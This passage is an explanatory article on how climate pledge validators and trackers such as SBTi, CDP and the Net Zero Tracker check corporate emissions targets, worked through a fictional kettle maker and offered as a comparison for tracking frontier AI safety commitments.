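# Corporate climate pledge trackers and target validators as models for tracking AI safety commitments

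## What is a corporate climate pledge, and who checks it?

A corporate climate pledge is a company's public promise to reduce the greenhouse gases it causes, usually with a percentage target and a deadline. The 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, does not bind companies, but many made their own pledges. NewClimate Institute's *Behind the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor* (2026) describes a wave of pledges around 2019, many of them so vague that outsiders could not tell a serious plan from an empty one.

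Several private organisations, none of them regulators, now check these pledges. The best known, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), approves targets that companies submit to it. Others grade what companies disclose, or review company reports without asking for permission.

### The terms, worked through one company

Ashby, a fictional maker of electric kettles, emitted 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2024. This unit expresses methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard that SBTi bases its rules on, sorts a company's emissions into three scopes.

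| Scope | What it covers | At Ashby | Tonnes in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources the company owns or controls | Gas furnaces, delivery vans | 20,000 |
| 2 | Generation of the energy it buys | Grid electricity for the factory | 30,000 |
| 3 | Everything else in its value chain | Suppliers' steel and plastic; the power customers use to boil water | 450,000 |

Scope 3 makes up 90% of Ashby's total emissions, and the GHG Protocol warns that Scope 3 can be a company's largest source. So if Ashby promises to halve the emissions from "our operations", meaning Scopes 1 and 2, it is promising to remove 25,000 tonnes, or 5% of its total. Emissions can also move between scopes. If Ashby closes its furnaces and buys the same parts from a contractor, the furnace emissions move from Scope 1 to Scope 3, but total emissions don't fall.

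A percentage cut is measured from a base year. Suppose Ashby promises to cut Scopes 1 and 2 by 42% between 2024 and 2030, from 50,000 tonnes to 29,000. If it had instead used an unusually busy year with 60,000 tonnes as its base, the same 42% cut would leave it at 34,800 tonnes, only 30% below its 2024 level. The rules in SBTi's *FAQs* therefore bar unrepresentative years, such as one distorted by a merger or a pandemic. They also require a company to restate its base-year emissions when a takeover, the sale of a business or a new calculation method changes the figure by 5% or more.

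Ashby's 2030 goal is a near-term target. Under the older version of SBTi's rules, a near-term target runs for five to ten years from the day the company submits it. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) fixes the period at five years and starts it from the company's latest data instead of a historical year. Both versions apply for now, because companies may keep using the older one until 31 January 2028, according to Watson (2026) in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*.

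A long-term target commits a company to cutting its emissions to a residual level by 2050 at the latest. Residual emissions are those that remain after the company has taken every measure contemplated in the scientific pathways. If that means a 90% cut across all three scopes for Ashby, 50,000 tonnes a year remain. A company reaches net zero when removals of greenhouse gases from the air balance its residual emissions. SBTi's *Key Terms* specifies that the removals must be durable and continue for as long as the company emits anything. Version 2.0 requires every company to set near-term targets, at least for Scopes 1 and 2, and makes net-zero targets optional. This priority makes sense because an outsider can check very little in 2027 about a promise for 2050.

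Companies have also claimed progress by buying carbon credits. A credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of emissions that a project somewhere else avoided, reduced or removed. The tonne is an estimate because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the project. Suppose Ashby still emits 40,000 tonnes from Scopes 1 and 2 in 2030 and buys 11,000 credits. The credits bring its total down to 29,000 on paper, but it has still missed its target because SBTi does not count credits towards targets. Version 2.0 offers voluntary recognition to companies that pay for credits or other climate projects, but only on top of their own cuts.

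### Committing, setting, validating, meeting

News reports often say a company has "signed up" to a science-based target, which can mean any of four different acts that can happen years apart.

In March 2024 Ashby signs a commitment letter, a public statement that it will set a target. The letter contains no figure for emissions. Outters (2024), in *What's in a commitment?*, explains that signing puts a company on SBTi's public list and gives it 24 months to develop a target and submit it. In SBTi's public register, the *Target Dashboard*, the Kazakh pharmaceutical company MEDSERVICE PLUS has an active commitment from July 2025 and a dash in each of the fields for scope, base year and target year. Outters, then SBTi's chief impact officer, defends commitments because a public promise helps staff gather data and win over colleagues, and may draw in competitors. She also grants that commitments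 without action could amount to empty promises. Companies can skip the commitment stage, and those that have only made a commitment may not use SBTi's logo.

In November 2025 Ashby's board adopts the 42% goal. The company has now set a target, and it can announce it the same day without any outsider's approval. The word "set" is somewhat confusing here, because SBTi's register long used the label "Targets set" for companies whose targets had already passed its review. SBTi was due to introduce new status terms on 24 September 2026 (Frerichs, 2026, *Upcoming changes to the SBTi Target Dashboard*).

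Ashby submits its target in February 2026. In a process called validation, SBTi's examiners compare the target with written criteria on matters such as coverage and speed. If it meets the criteria, SBTi publishes it; if not, the company gets comments and may try again. Ashby passes in July 2026, which means that a 42% cut is steep enough under SBTi's rules, though Ashby may not have replaced any furnaces yet.

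Nobody can know whether Ashby has met its target until 2031, when it adds up its emissions for 2030. For most of its history, SBTi had no settled way of judging whether companies had met their targets. It asked them to publish their progress every year while it researched how to assess them. Version 2.0 adds a review at the end of each five-year cycle, which Watson presents as a move from validating ambition to recognising "company-reported progress". Larger companies will need an independent auditor to check their progress report. Companies pursue targets on a best-efforts basis, which means SBTi expects them to use the means they control but does not ask them to guarantee the result. If Ashby ended 2030 at 35,000 tonnes, it could stay in the scheme if it explained the gap, satisfied SBTi's rules on minimum progress and took on a steeper target for the next cycle.

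### The checking bodies

SBTi grew out of a partnership between CDP, the UN Global Compact, the World Resources Institute (WRI) and the conservation group WWF. SBTi's *About us* also lists the We Mean Business Coalition as a founder. WRI's *This is Leadership* says the partners had been working together for about a year when they went public, and UNFCCC's *More Business Action Needed for 2°C Goal* (2015) dates the launch to 20 May 2015. They aimed to recruit 100 companies by the end of that year. WRI cited an assessment of 70 of the world's largest listed emitters, only 28 of which had targets in line with climate science. SBTi is now a charity in England and Wales. It writes the standards, and its wholly owned subsidiary, SBTi Services, validates companies' targets against them. Its money comes from core funding, project grants and the fees companies pay for validation.

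CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, is older. It asks companies questions and scores their answers. Paul Dickinson, Tessa Tennant, Jeremy Smith and Paul Simpson founded it in London. Simpson, in *Stepping down as CEO*, recalls that they sent their first letter to 500 companies in 2002 with the backing of 35 investors. The letter referred to risks from "the perception of climate change" because some investors would not sign anything that treated climate change as a fact. The founders hoped for 100 replies and got 245. The process is much the same today, with more than 540 financial institutions asking over 43,000 companies to disclose in 2026, according to CDP's *About Us*. CDP says 22,100 companies disclose through it. Governments and foundations give it grants, and it also charges for services. CDP's *How We Are Funded* lists many disclosing companies that paid an enhanced fee in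 2024. A CDP score measures a company's disclosure and management, and a company can earn one without any validated target.

The Net Zero Tracker is a tracker in the strict sense, meaning that it records and rates pledges from public documents. It doesn't require those it assesses to apply or reply. Guilliams (2021) announced its launch on 27 October 2021 on behalf of four partners: the Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit in Britain, the Data-Driven EnviroLab at the University of North Carolina, NewClimate Institute and Oxford Net Zero. Volunteers do part of the work. Foundations provide all of the funding, according to Net Zero Tracker's *About & Contact* (2024). For each country, large region, large city and large listed company, the Tracker records whether a net-zero target exists and whether it has the features that would make it believable, such as a published plan.

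NewClimate Institute, a research non-profit founded in 2014, also produces the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. The Net Zero Tracker covers about 2,000 companies in little detail, while the Monitor's researchers study 20 to 25 multinationals at a time and spend days on each company's reports. They look at which emissions a target leaves out, how the company plans to meet it, and whether the business is changing. Since 2022 they have published four editions covering 55 companies, and have rated none of them "high integrity" overall. None of the 20 companies in the 2025 edition reached even the middle grade, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025). NewClimate Institute's retrospective on the project does not name a funder.

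The Climate Action Tracker has a name similar to the others, but it rates governments, not companies. Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute run it, and it has published since 2009. According to Climate Action Tracker's *What is CAT?*, it covers 34 countries and the EU, which together produce about 85% of global emissions. Foundations and the German government fund it. The International Climate Initiative's project page, *Climate Action Tracker*, lists about 14 million euros from the German government for 2016 to 2029.

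The Climate Action Tracker still belongs in the comparison, mainly because of its method but also because NewClimate Institute had spent years rating governments before it helped start the two company projects. The tracker estimates the emissions that would follow if a government kept its pledge and, separately, the emissions its actual policies are likely to produce. It then runs both totals through a climate model to estimate warming, which gives a numerical measure of the gap between pledge and policy. People who track company pledges would like to measure the same gap, but company data rarely allow it.

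### How many companies have pledged

SBTi (2026) reported that 9,764 companies had validated targets at the end of 2025, up 40% in a year, and that 2,325 of them also had a validated net-zero target. By late November 2026, more than 12,000 companies had science-based targets, according to SBTi's count as cited in *What you need to set science based targets* (Wright, 2026).

The total of 9,764 makes the scheme look slightly better than it is. More than half were small and medium-sized firms or financial institutions, and the small firms have a simpler route that requires no near-term target for Scope 3. Among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies, by the *Forbes* ranking, about a third had validated targets. Oil and gas producers cannot take part because SBTi has suspended commitments and validations for fossil fuel companies until it has a method for them.

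Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (6 November 2026) found that 1,246 of 1,957 large listed companies (64%) had net-zero targets, up from 417 in 2020. This count includes targets that no one has validated. The rise has now stalled, and 384 of the companies have no emissions target of any kind. Only 11% meet all seven of the Tracker's minimum criteria for a credible target.

### Why set AI beside this

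Companies that build the most capable AI models make similar promises. Many have published a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, with terms the developers chose themselves. To judge whether a developer has kept its word, outsiders depend heavily on what it decides to release. The worry in both fields is what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that can be made and broken without penalty and so gives the listener little information. Ashby's letter of March 2024 comes close to cheap talk. Outside checking is meant to make such statements credible, and there is a decade of evidence from climate pledges about whether it does.

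## How does the Science Based Targets initiative approve a target?

SBTi's examiners check a target against written criteria but do not recalculate the company's emissions. SBTi (2026) states in Version 2.0 that neither it nor any validation body it recognises independently verifies the data. The company and any auditor it hires remain responsible for accuracy. An outsider can therefore learn from a validation that a promise is large enough, provided the company has counted its emissions correctly.

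### From registration to the dashboard

A company first registers with SBTi, which confirms that it is eligible. The company can also make a public commitment at this stage, as Ashby did. Fossil fuel producers aren't eligible, though SBTi makes exceptions for some businesses close to the industry, such as those that earn less than half their revenue from selling and distributing fossil fuels. SBTi plans to start scoping a standard for oil and gas companies in 2027, according to NewClimate Institute's review *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026).

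The company next compiles an inventory, a count of its emissions in its base year. It has to decide what the inventory covers, such as which subsidiaries to include. Under Version 2.0, the inventory covers the whole corporate group by default, and a subsidiary can apply by itself only if it runs as a distinct business. Scopes 1 and 2 are fairly easy for Ashby to count because it has its gas and electricity bills. For Scope 3, it has to estimate how often its customers boil water and how much carbon their electricity carries. Version 2.0 requires companies to disclose such estimates and any material gaps, which matters because every later percentage is calculated from the inventory.

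The company then picks a method for calculating its target and submits the result to SBTi Services. When a target passes, SBTi lists it on the Target Dashboard. Version 2.0 also requires companies to publish the share of their emissions the target covers, their reasons for leaving anything out, and the emissions they expect in the target year.

### How large a cut Version 1 requires

Most companies with validated targets today set them under Version 1 or its companion document for near-term targets. The usual method there, absolute contraction, takes the same number of tonnes off every year. For Scopes 1 and 2 the rate is 4.2% of base-year emissions, which SBTi derived from scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. With a base year of 2020 or earlier, the formula is:

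minimum cut = 4.2% × (target year − base year)

A company counting from 2018 to 2030 needs a cut of 12 × 4.2%, or 50.4%. For later base years, the count starts in 2020 anyway:

minimum cut = 4.2% × (target year − 2020)

That is how Ashby arrived at 42%. It has only six years between 2024 and 2030, but the formula requires ten years' worth of cuts, so Ashby must cut an average of 7% of its base-year emissions a year. Without this rule, a company could lower its target by waiting. SBTi adjusted the method for recent base years in Version 1.3.1, which took effect on 14 April 2026, two months after Ashby submitted.

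Ashby's 42% target would not have passed alone. Except for small firms, Version 1 requires a company to set a Scope 3 target if Scope 3 makes up at least 40% of its total emissions, and Ashby's makes up 90%. The Scope 3 target needs to cover only about two-thirds of those emissions. It can also be slower, in line with keeping warming "well below" 2°C, which for absolute cuts means 2.5% a year instead of 4.2%.

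For Ashby, two-thirds of Scope 3 is 300,000 tonnes, and ten years at 2.5% makes a cut of 25%, or 75,000 tonnes. Scopes 1 and 2 contribute another 21,000. If the uncovered third of Scope 3 stays level, Ashby will meet both targets by cutting its total emissions by 19%, from 500,000 tonnes to 404,000, though it can truthfully advertise a validated 42% target.

Version 1 offers other methods too. A company can promise to buy renewable electricity instead of cutting Scope 2 emissions, reaching 80% by 2025 and 100% by 2030. For Scope 3 it can promise that a certain share of its suppliers will set targets of their own. Or it can set an intensity target, which limits emissions per product or per unit of economic value and has to fall by 7% a year, compounding:

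intensity after n years = starting intensity × 0.93ⁿ

After six years, Ashby's intensity would be 35% lower, but if its sales grew by 10% a year, the emissions covered would still rise by about 15%. SBTi dropped this option from Version 2.0 because, according to its *Main Changes Document* (2026), no science-based pathway supported it.

A net-zero target under Version 1 adds a long-term cut of at least 90% by 2050 in most sectors. Hans and Mooldijk state the same rule as a limit of 5 to 10% on residual emissions. They also report that a long-term target must cover at least 90% of emissions. If Ashby left out 10% of its Scope 3 emissions and cut the rest by 90%, its Scope 3 emissions would fall by 81%. Long-term targets set under Version 2.0 must cover all emissions.

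### The five-year review

SBTi introduced a mandatory review in 2019 so that the targets on its register would keep up with changes in the science and the criteria. SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026) sets out the current procedure. The review period starts at the end of the month five years after SBTi last published validated targets for the company. The company then has six months to submit a review form, if it needs one, and 12 months to submit revised targets. It can ask for more time if it wants to move to Version 2.0 and can show that it has prepared. Just over 300 of more than 11,600 companies with validated targets had to review them by the end of 2026.

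A company whose target still meets the criteria doesn't have to change it. The review assesses the target, so a company could pass without having cut any emissions. SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026), which explains the reasoning behind Version 2.0, acknowledges that the older system had no standardised way to assess progress and no formal requirement to set a new target when one ran out. This leaves a gap for Ashby, whose target SBTi approved in July 2026. Its review is due at the end of July 2031, seven months after the target year ends.

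### What Version 2.0 asks for

SBTi published Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard on 11 June 2026 and will accept targets under it from 1 February 2027. SBTi's web page *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* confirms 31 January 2028 as the last day for Version 1, although the standard itself gives the end of 2027. Companies with approved targets can keep them for the rest of their cycle, subject to the five-year review, according to SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here* (2026).

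A company's requirements depend on its category. Category A includes every company with turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 employees. In high-income countries, it also includes companies that emit 10,000 tonnes or more in Scopes 1 and 2, and companies that pass two of three lower thresholds: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees. All others are in Category B and can skip the Scope 3 target, the published transition plan and the audit of base-year data.

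In a high-income country, Ashby's 50,000 tonnes from Scopes 1 and 2 would put it in Category A whatever its turnover. If its parent company were incorporated in India, with 900 employees and a turnover of €200 million, Ashby would fall into Category B, and 90% of its emissions would need no target. SBTi presents the lighter rules as an accommodation for small firms and lower-income countries, but they mean that a Category B company's validated target may cover only a small part of its footprint.

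Version 2.0 requires companies to set separate targets for Scope 1 and Scope 2. Under Version 1, Ashby could have met its combined target just by switching its electricity supply, which would have cut its Scope 2 emissions from 30,000 tonnes to 9,000, without changing its furnaces or vans. For its Scope 1 target, a company can choose a straight line, follow an intensity pathway for its sector, or draw up a schedule for retiring its equipment. The schedule suits companies with a few large, long-lived assets, such as furnaces, because their emissions fall in steps as those assets close. Companies that choose the schedule or the intensity pathway must also set a long-term Scope 1 target and publish their transition plan straight away.

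For Scope 2, a company can set a target for its emissions or for its share of low-carbon electricity, which now includes nuclear power. Many companies buy certificates showing that a generator produced a given amount of clean power. They usually match these to their consumption over a year, so a factory can cover its night shifts with certificates from solar panels. An earlier draft would have required large electricity users to start matching hourly by 2030. The final text only requires companies to report how much of their consumption is matched hourly in any grid region where they use at least 10 gigawatt-hours a year, and offers public recognition to those that match half or more. Hans and Mooldijk consider this a missed opportunity because they think hourly matching drives investment in new clean power. SBTi has asked for evidence on this and may revisit it.

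The GHG Protocol divides Scope 3 into 15 categories, such as purchased goods, business travel and the use of sold products. A Category A company must cover every category that makes up at least 5% of its Scope 3 emissions, except investments, which have their own standard. This requirement replaces the two-thirds rule. The company may exclude employee commuting and certain emissions it cannot practically influence, but it must report how much it excluded and why.

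The company can then set its Scope 3 target in one of three ways. The first is to cut total Scope 3 emissions by the same amount each year. The second is to increase the share of its direct suppliers or customers that are moving towards net zero. The third is to set targets for particular activities, such as the share of its steel that comes from low-carbon producers.

Boiling water produces a large part of Ashby's Scope 3 emissions. These count as use of sold products, a category for which Version 2.0 has a special clause. If Ashby could show that no available type of target was reasonable for its kettles, it could address an equal amount of emissions elsewhere or apply to SBTi for an exception. With an exception, it would still need a 2050 target, a plan with milestones and annual reports. SBTi calls the clause tightly constrained, but Hans and Mooldijk worry that some companies will use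 it to exclude product use from their near-term targets altogether. A kettle maker should find it hard to qualify, since it can sell more efficient kettles, but SBTi hasn't yet written the procedure for deciding such cases.

**Net-zero targets.** Hans and Mooldijk say these targets were mandatory under Version 1 and became optional in Version 2.0. SBTi replies in a footnote that Version 2.0 merges two earlier documents, one of which already let companies stop at near-term targets. SBTi's data support this reply, since fewer than a quarter of the companies with validated targets at the end of 2025 had a validated net-zero target.

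Every company must now have a board-approved transition plan that describes what it will do to meet its targets and what obstacles it could face. If relevant, the plan must include a commitment to phase out revenue from products and services that depend on unabated fossil fuels, meaning fuels burned without capturing the emissions. Category A companies have up to 15 months after validation to publish their plans.

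The examiners check that a plan exists and contains the required elements, not whether it would work. Ashby could write that it will replace its gas furnaces with electric ones in 2029, subject to a grid connection. The examiners would look for the action, the date and the dependency, but they wouldn't ask the grid operator whether the connection is likely. SBTi expects investors and others to assess whether the plan is feasible once it is public, which depends on them reading it.

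Category A companies must hire an independent auditor to check their base-year inventory to at least "limited" assurance, the weaker of the two usual levels. Roughly, limited assurance means the auditor found no sign that the figures are wrong, but did less testing than it would need to state that they are right. The audit, which Version 1 did not require, adds an outside check on figures that SBTi does not verify itself.

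### Best efforts and the End-of-cycle Assessment

Francesco Starace, SBTi's chair, argues for the best-efforts basis in the foreword to Version 2.0. He writes that many companies set targets in good faith and then ran into suppliers they could not control, technologies not yet available at scale, and investment cycles that didn't fit the target period. He argues that a standard that ignored these barriers would help neither the companies nor the transition. SBTi's *Our 2026-2030 strategy* identifies Scope 3 as the area where companies depend most on others.

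The argument is persuasive for much of Scope 3. Ashby has no say in how its customers' power stations run, and if SBTi expelled companies for other people's emissions, companies would have good reason to promise less or not join. The argument is weaker for furnaces and vans that Ashby owns and can replace, but the best-efforts basis applies to all targets, and the company itself reports which barriers held it back. As a partial safeguard, SBTi requires companies to describe their barriers and their response to them every year, and a barrier does not change a company's progress figure.

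SBTi calls the review at the end of the five years the End-of-cycle Assessment. The company compares its emissions in the target year with those in the base year, scope by scope, and reports what it did. For Category A companies, the auditor's check of this report again needs to provide only limited assurance. A validation body then reviews the report against SBTi's criteria, within 12 months of the end of the target period. SBTi explains in its account of the revision that it dropped the name used in its drafts, Performance Assessment, to avoid overstating the validation body's role. SBTi also explored spot checks in the second draft, but the final model has only two assessments, one of the target and one at the end of the cycle.

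Actions outside a company's own supply chain can also count as progress. SBTi's "implementation hierarchy" ranks direct cuts first, then actions within a system the company shares with others, such as a gas grid, and finally actions elsewhere in the same sector, for companies that can show they face structural constraints. Suppose Ashby can't get low-carbon steel from its suppliers and buys certificates that support a low-carbon steelworks serving other customers. If the purchase meets SBTi's conditions, Ashby can report it as an action towards its target, even though the steel in its kettles hasn't changed. It has to list the certificates separately and may claim only that it contributed to changing the system, not that it reduced its emissions. Hans and Mooldijk point out that SBTi's own evidence review, in March 2025, found limited consensus on whether such certificates can support claims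 about emissions.

SBTi has promised to publish an Assurance Manual containing the minimum progress criteria, which decide whether a company that falls short can stay in the scheme. The manual had probably not come out by late November 2026, because it was not among the submission and validation documents that SBTi listed for Version 2.0. Until it comes out, nobody outside SBTi can tell how much progress a company must make to stay in the scheme.

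A simple example shows how much depends on the missing number. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes in 2025 and plans to cut emissions by 4,000 tonnes a year, reaching zero in 2050. SBTi's pathways actually end at a small residual amount, but zero simplifies the arithmetic. The company's target for 2030 is 80,000 tonnes, but it emits 95,000 that year.

Under Version 2.0, each new cycle starts from the latest data, so the company replaces its old line with one that runs from 95,000 tonnes in 2030 to zero in 2050. The new line falls by 4,750 tonnes a year, reaching 71,250 in 2035, where the original plan had 60,000. SBTi is right that a company that misses gets a steeper target, but the steeper line only brings it to zero on the original date and never makes up for the extra emissions on the way. Over the 25 years, emissions total 1,250,000 tonnes on the original line and 1,437,500 on the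 new path. That is 187,500 tonnes, or 15%, more, even if the company hits every target after 2030.

Warming depends on total emissions, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time. To keep to its original total, the company would have to reach zero emissions around 2046. SBTi recommends that companies buy carbon removals if they miss their targets. These could in principle cover the excess, but SBTi doesn't require them or count them as progress.

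In its first cycle the company delivered a quarter of the cut it had promised. If it did the same in every later cycle, redrawing its line each time, its record would look like this:

| Cycle | Tonnes at the start | Target for the end | Tonnes reached | Yearly cut required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 95,000 | 4,000 |
| 2030–2035 | 95,000 | 71,250 | 89,063 | 4,750 |
| 2035–2040 | 89,063 | 59,375 | 81,641 | 5,938 |
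| 2040–2045 | 81,641 | 40,820 | 71,436 | 8,164 |
| 2045–2050 | 71,436 | 0 | 53,577 | 14,287 |

The company would have had a target in line with net zero throughout, and would still emit more than half its original amount in 2050. SBTi presumably doesn't intend to allow this, but preventing it would depend on the minimum progress criteria and how firmly validation bodies apply them. The steepening line would not be enough on its own, because it requires the fastest cuts in the final years, when a company with this record is least likely to make them.

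Version 2.0 already ties one reward to results. From their second cycle, companies that want SBTi's recognition for funding climate action beyond their own emissions cuts must show substantial progress on each near-term target, consistent with its expected trajectory. SBTi could have set a similar requirement for companies that only want to renew their targets, and may still do so in the manual.

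### Can outsiders compare validated targets?

NewClimate Institute's main objection to Version 2.0 is that two companies in the same business can pick different types of target, of very different quality, and receive the same validation. NewClimate Institute (2025) raised this in the second public consultation, and Hans and Mooldijk repeat it in their review of the final text. They especially doubt targets for the share of suppliers or customers moving towards net zero. They argue that these are loosely defined, and they know of little evidence that such targets work.

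Suppose one of Ashby's competitors promises to cut its Scope 3 emissions by a quarter, while Ashby promises that suppliers accounting for 60% of its spending will be on their way to net zero. The initiative would approve both targets. A retailer choosing between the two companies can't tell which promise is larger, because converting Ashby's into tonnes requires a forecast of what each supplier will do. Version 2.0 helps a little by requiring companies to publish their method and their projected emissions in the target year, but the retailer would have to look these up.

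Companies and investors often use a validation to avoid that work. The SBTi standard is widely regarded as the benchmark for a credible net-zero commitment, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net Zero Standard version 2.0 published*. For several years, companies and investors will also have to track which version of the standard a company used, because targets set under both versions will be in force at the same time.

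*Intent to integrity* (Hans, 2026) describes a case of this kind under Version 1, comparing the fashion companies H&M and Shein, which both hold SBTi validations. H&M backs its target of a 56% cut by 2030 with a commitment to renewable electricity across its whole supply chain. Shein's renewable energy commitment covers only its own operations, although about 95% of its emissions come from its value chain. SBTi validated Shein's 2030 target as consistent with 1.5°C, but Hans, a member of SBTi's expert group on Scope 3, calculates that the company could meet it while emitting more than twice as much as in 2021. However, Version 1 had fewer options than Version 2.0, and SBTi still gave both companies the same validation, so having fewer options would not be enough to make validations comparable.

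SBTi defends the flexibility on the same grounds as best efforts. It argues that a steelmaker with two furnaces and a retailer with 10,000 suppliers have different ways to cut emissions, and that a target works better if it is tied to decisions the company makes, such as what it buys and when it replaces equipment. SBTi tested the draft rules with real data from 52 companies and ran two public consultations. It heard a great deal about practical obstacles, since three-quarters of the survey responses in each consultation came from industry and a tenth or less from civil society.

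The differences between the steelmaker and the retailer are a good reason to have different rules for different industries, but a weaker reason to let two kettle makers, or two fashion companies, choose from the same long list of options. Hans and Mooldijk similarly want tighter rules within each sector, such as a required share of zero-emission vehicles in a carmaker's sales, rather than a return to a single formula. They also want perhaps a "gold" validation for companies that go well beyond the minimum. SBTi was already working on new standards for carmakers and power companies when Version 2.0 came out.

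## How do CDP and the independent trackers judge companies?

CDP gives companies letter grades, and several independent trackers also rate them. These ratings help outsiders compare companies' climate records, whereas SBTi is little help because it either validates a target or doesn't. CDP grades a company's answers to a questionnaire, and most outsiders cannot freely read those answers. The trackers rely on what companies have published.

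### Who asks, and what CDP asks

Investors, banks and large buyers use CDP to request data from companies they invest in, lend to or buy from. Campaigns such as RE100, whose members promise to use only renewable electricity, also request data through CDP. According to CDP, 640 investors requested data this way in 2025, and more than 270 buyers sent requests to about 45,000 of their suppliers. Companies can also report without being asked. CDP cannot legally require companies to answer, so the requests work mainly through commercial pressure. If a supermarket chain that sells a third of Ashby's kettles wants the data, Ashby will probably supply it.

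CDP's 2026 questionnaire opened in June and closed in October. Large companies fill in the full version, and smaller ones may use a shorter one. CDP groups the questions into modules such as governance, business strategy and environmental performance, and adds questions for particular industries. Every company answers the climate questions, but CDP asks about forests and water only if the company's requesters want the answers, its business has a large effect on either, or it chooses to respond. CDP grades climate, forests and water separately. In 2026 it began introducing an AI tool, built with the firm Briink, that reads a company's own reports and suggests answers, which the company's staff can accept, edit or ignore.

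CDP has scored companies since 2010. The grades run from D– to A in four levels, with two grades in each.

| Grades | Level | What earns points | What Ashby might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| D–, D | Disclosure | Complete answers | Report its emissions for all three scopes |
| C–, C | Awareness | Assessing how environmental issues and the business affect each other | Estimate what a carbon tax would add to the price of steel |
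| B–, B | Management | Evidence of action | Start replacing its vans |
| A–, A | Leadership | Best practice | Publish a transition plan in line with 1.5°C and track its progress |

A company can therefore earn a D just by filling in the form properly. A C shows that it has studied the problem, but CDP cautions that the company may have done nothing beyond its first assessments.

Companies climb one level at a time. To move up, a company must reach a minimum score and meet every essential criterion for the next level. If Ashby had enough points for a B but missed one essential criterion for that level, CDP would keep it in the C band. Before 2024, CDP had essential criteria only for the A grade. It then added them to the climate score at the Awareness, Management and Leadership levels, which made it harder for companies to make up for a serious gap with good answers elsewhere.

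At the two lower levels, the score is the percentage of available points that a company earned. At the two upper levels, CDP weights categories differently depending on the industry, usually giving more weight to governance and target-setting. For the Leadership level, CDP looks for things such as a public transition plan, work with suppliers, and an SBTi-validated target for Scopes 1 and 2. CDP did not include a viable net-zero target among the essential criteria in 2024, but it intended to add one later.

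CDP revises its scoring method every year and warns that companies may lose an A if they don't improve. This is reasonable for a scheme meant to encourage progress, but it makes grades from different years hard to compare. Ashby could fall from an A to a B after doing the same things in both years.

### How far does CDP check the answers?

Software does most of CDP's scoring. For free-text answers, CDP also uses an outside scoring partner that it has trained and accredited. CDP staff then check that the scores are accurate and consistent. These checks mostly test whether the scoring rules were applied correctly, rather than whether Ashby accurately reports how much gas its furnaces burn.

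CDP scores only what a company puts in its response, and it ignores links and attachments unless the scoring rules call for them. Until the final stage of the Leadership level, it does not consider whether a company left out significant activities. So if a journalist found that Ashby had left a factory out of its inventory, the discovery would probably not affect a B score.

CDP applies its strongest outside check to the A List, its annual list of top scorers. According to Gaia Company's *Carbon disclosure project examples*, a guide for companies that report to CDP, the 2026 criteria require an independent third party to verify all of a company's reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions and at least 70% of its Scope 3 emissions. Ashby would need verification for its 50,000 tonnes from Scopes 1 and 2 and for 315,000 tonnes from Scope 3. The remaining 135,000 tonnes, nearly three times its Scope 1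 and 2 emissions combined, could go unverified. Companies with lower grades may also have hired a verifier, but readers can't tell from the grade alone.

The level of checking matters because companies can prepare for the questionnaire with the scoring criteria in mind. BSI, the British standards body, advises them to look for missing data points and to prioritize the essential criteria for the level they want. Preparing improves a company's conduct if a criterion requires action, such as having its emissions verified, but if the criterion requires only an answer, the company's grade may go up without any change in its operations. CDP hopes its scoring will improve conduct and describes its method as a roadmap to best practice.

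CDP tells companies that its scores reflect the quality and maturity of their disclosure "rather than absolute environmental performance", so an A does not necessarily mean low emissions. A kettle maker with twice Ashby's emissions could get a higher grade than Ashby if it understood those emissions better and had a more developed system for managing them. Investors may find the grades useful, since a company that has studied its risks is probably a safer investment.

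### Companies that don't answer

CDP used to give an F to companies that ignored investors' requests to disclose environmental data. Portala (2022) reported in *'Far Too Many' Companies Fail to Disclose Environmental Data, CDP Shows* that more than 29,500 firms got an F in 2022. CDP's online rules still described the F in late 2024, but CDP now marks such companies "Did not disclose". For both labels, CDP explained that failing to answer does not reflect a company's environmental stewardship.

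The new label is more accurate, because a company that sends no data hasn't failed a test of its conduct. But it probably puts less pressure on companies to answer, because an F is on the same scale as an A and a newspaper can print it without explanation. The current label applies only to requests from investors in CDP's capital markets programme. If the supermarket alone had asked Ashby for data, Ashby could refuse without getting the label, though it would still have to deal with the supermarket.

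### What the public learns from a grade

CDP scored nearly 20,000 companies in 2025 and put 899 of them on the A List, according to its *Scores and A Lists*. In 2026, 6% of companies earned a top score, according to Sustainability Online's *Small group of businesses taking the lead on environmental stewardship, says CDP* (2026). For climate alone, 5% earned a top score and a quarter got a C or D. If that quarter includes C– and D–, about 70% of companies shared three neighbouring climate grades, B–, B and A–.

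The answers that would help a reader tell those companies apart have become harder to get. Until the end of 2024, anyone with a CDP login could usually view about 20 public responses. CDP has since suspended this while it works out a permanent system. Investors who have signed up to CDP, members of its supply chain programme and companies that pay for certain services can still get the data. Journalists have to ask the media team, and most other organisations need a licence. Indian securities rules also bar companies listed there from sharing their CDP scores externally within the country.

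An outsider may therefore know that Ashby has a B without being able to check why. Someone who doubts the grade can still read Ashby's annual report, but they would have to assess the company afresh from different evidence.

### What the Net Zero Tracker looks for

Volunteers for the Net Zero Tracker read company reports, websites and other public primary sources and record what they find in a fixed set of fields. Green (2026), in *Beyond the Snapshot*, describes how more than 700 volunteers from 92 countries built the Tracker's historical dataset. They receive training and review one another's work, and the team checks and reconciles every data point before publishing it. The dataset tracks more than 4,000 governments and companies monthly from 2015, including each target's year, interim targets and the emissions covered.

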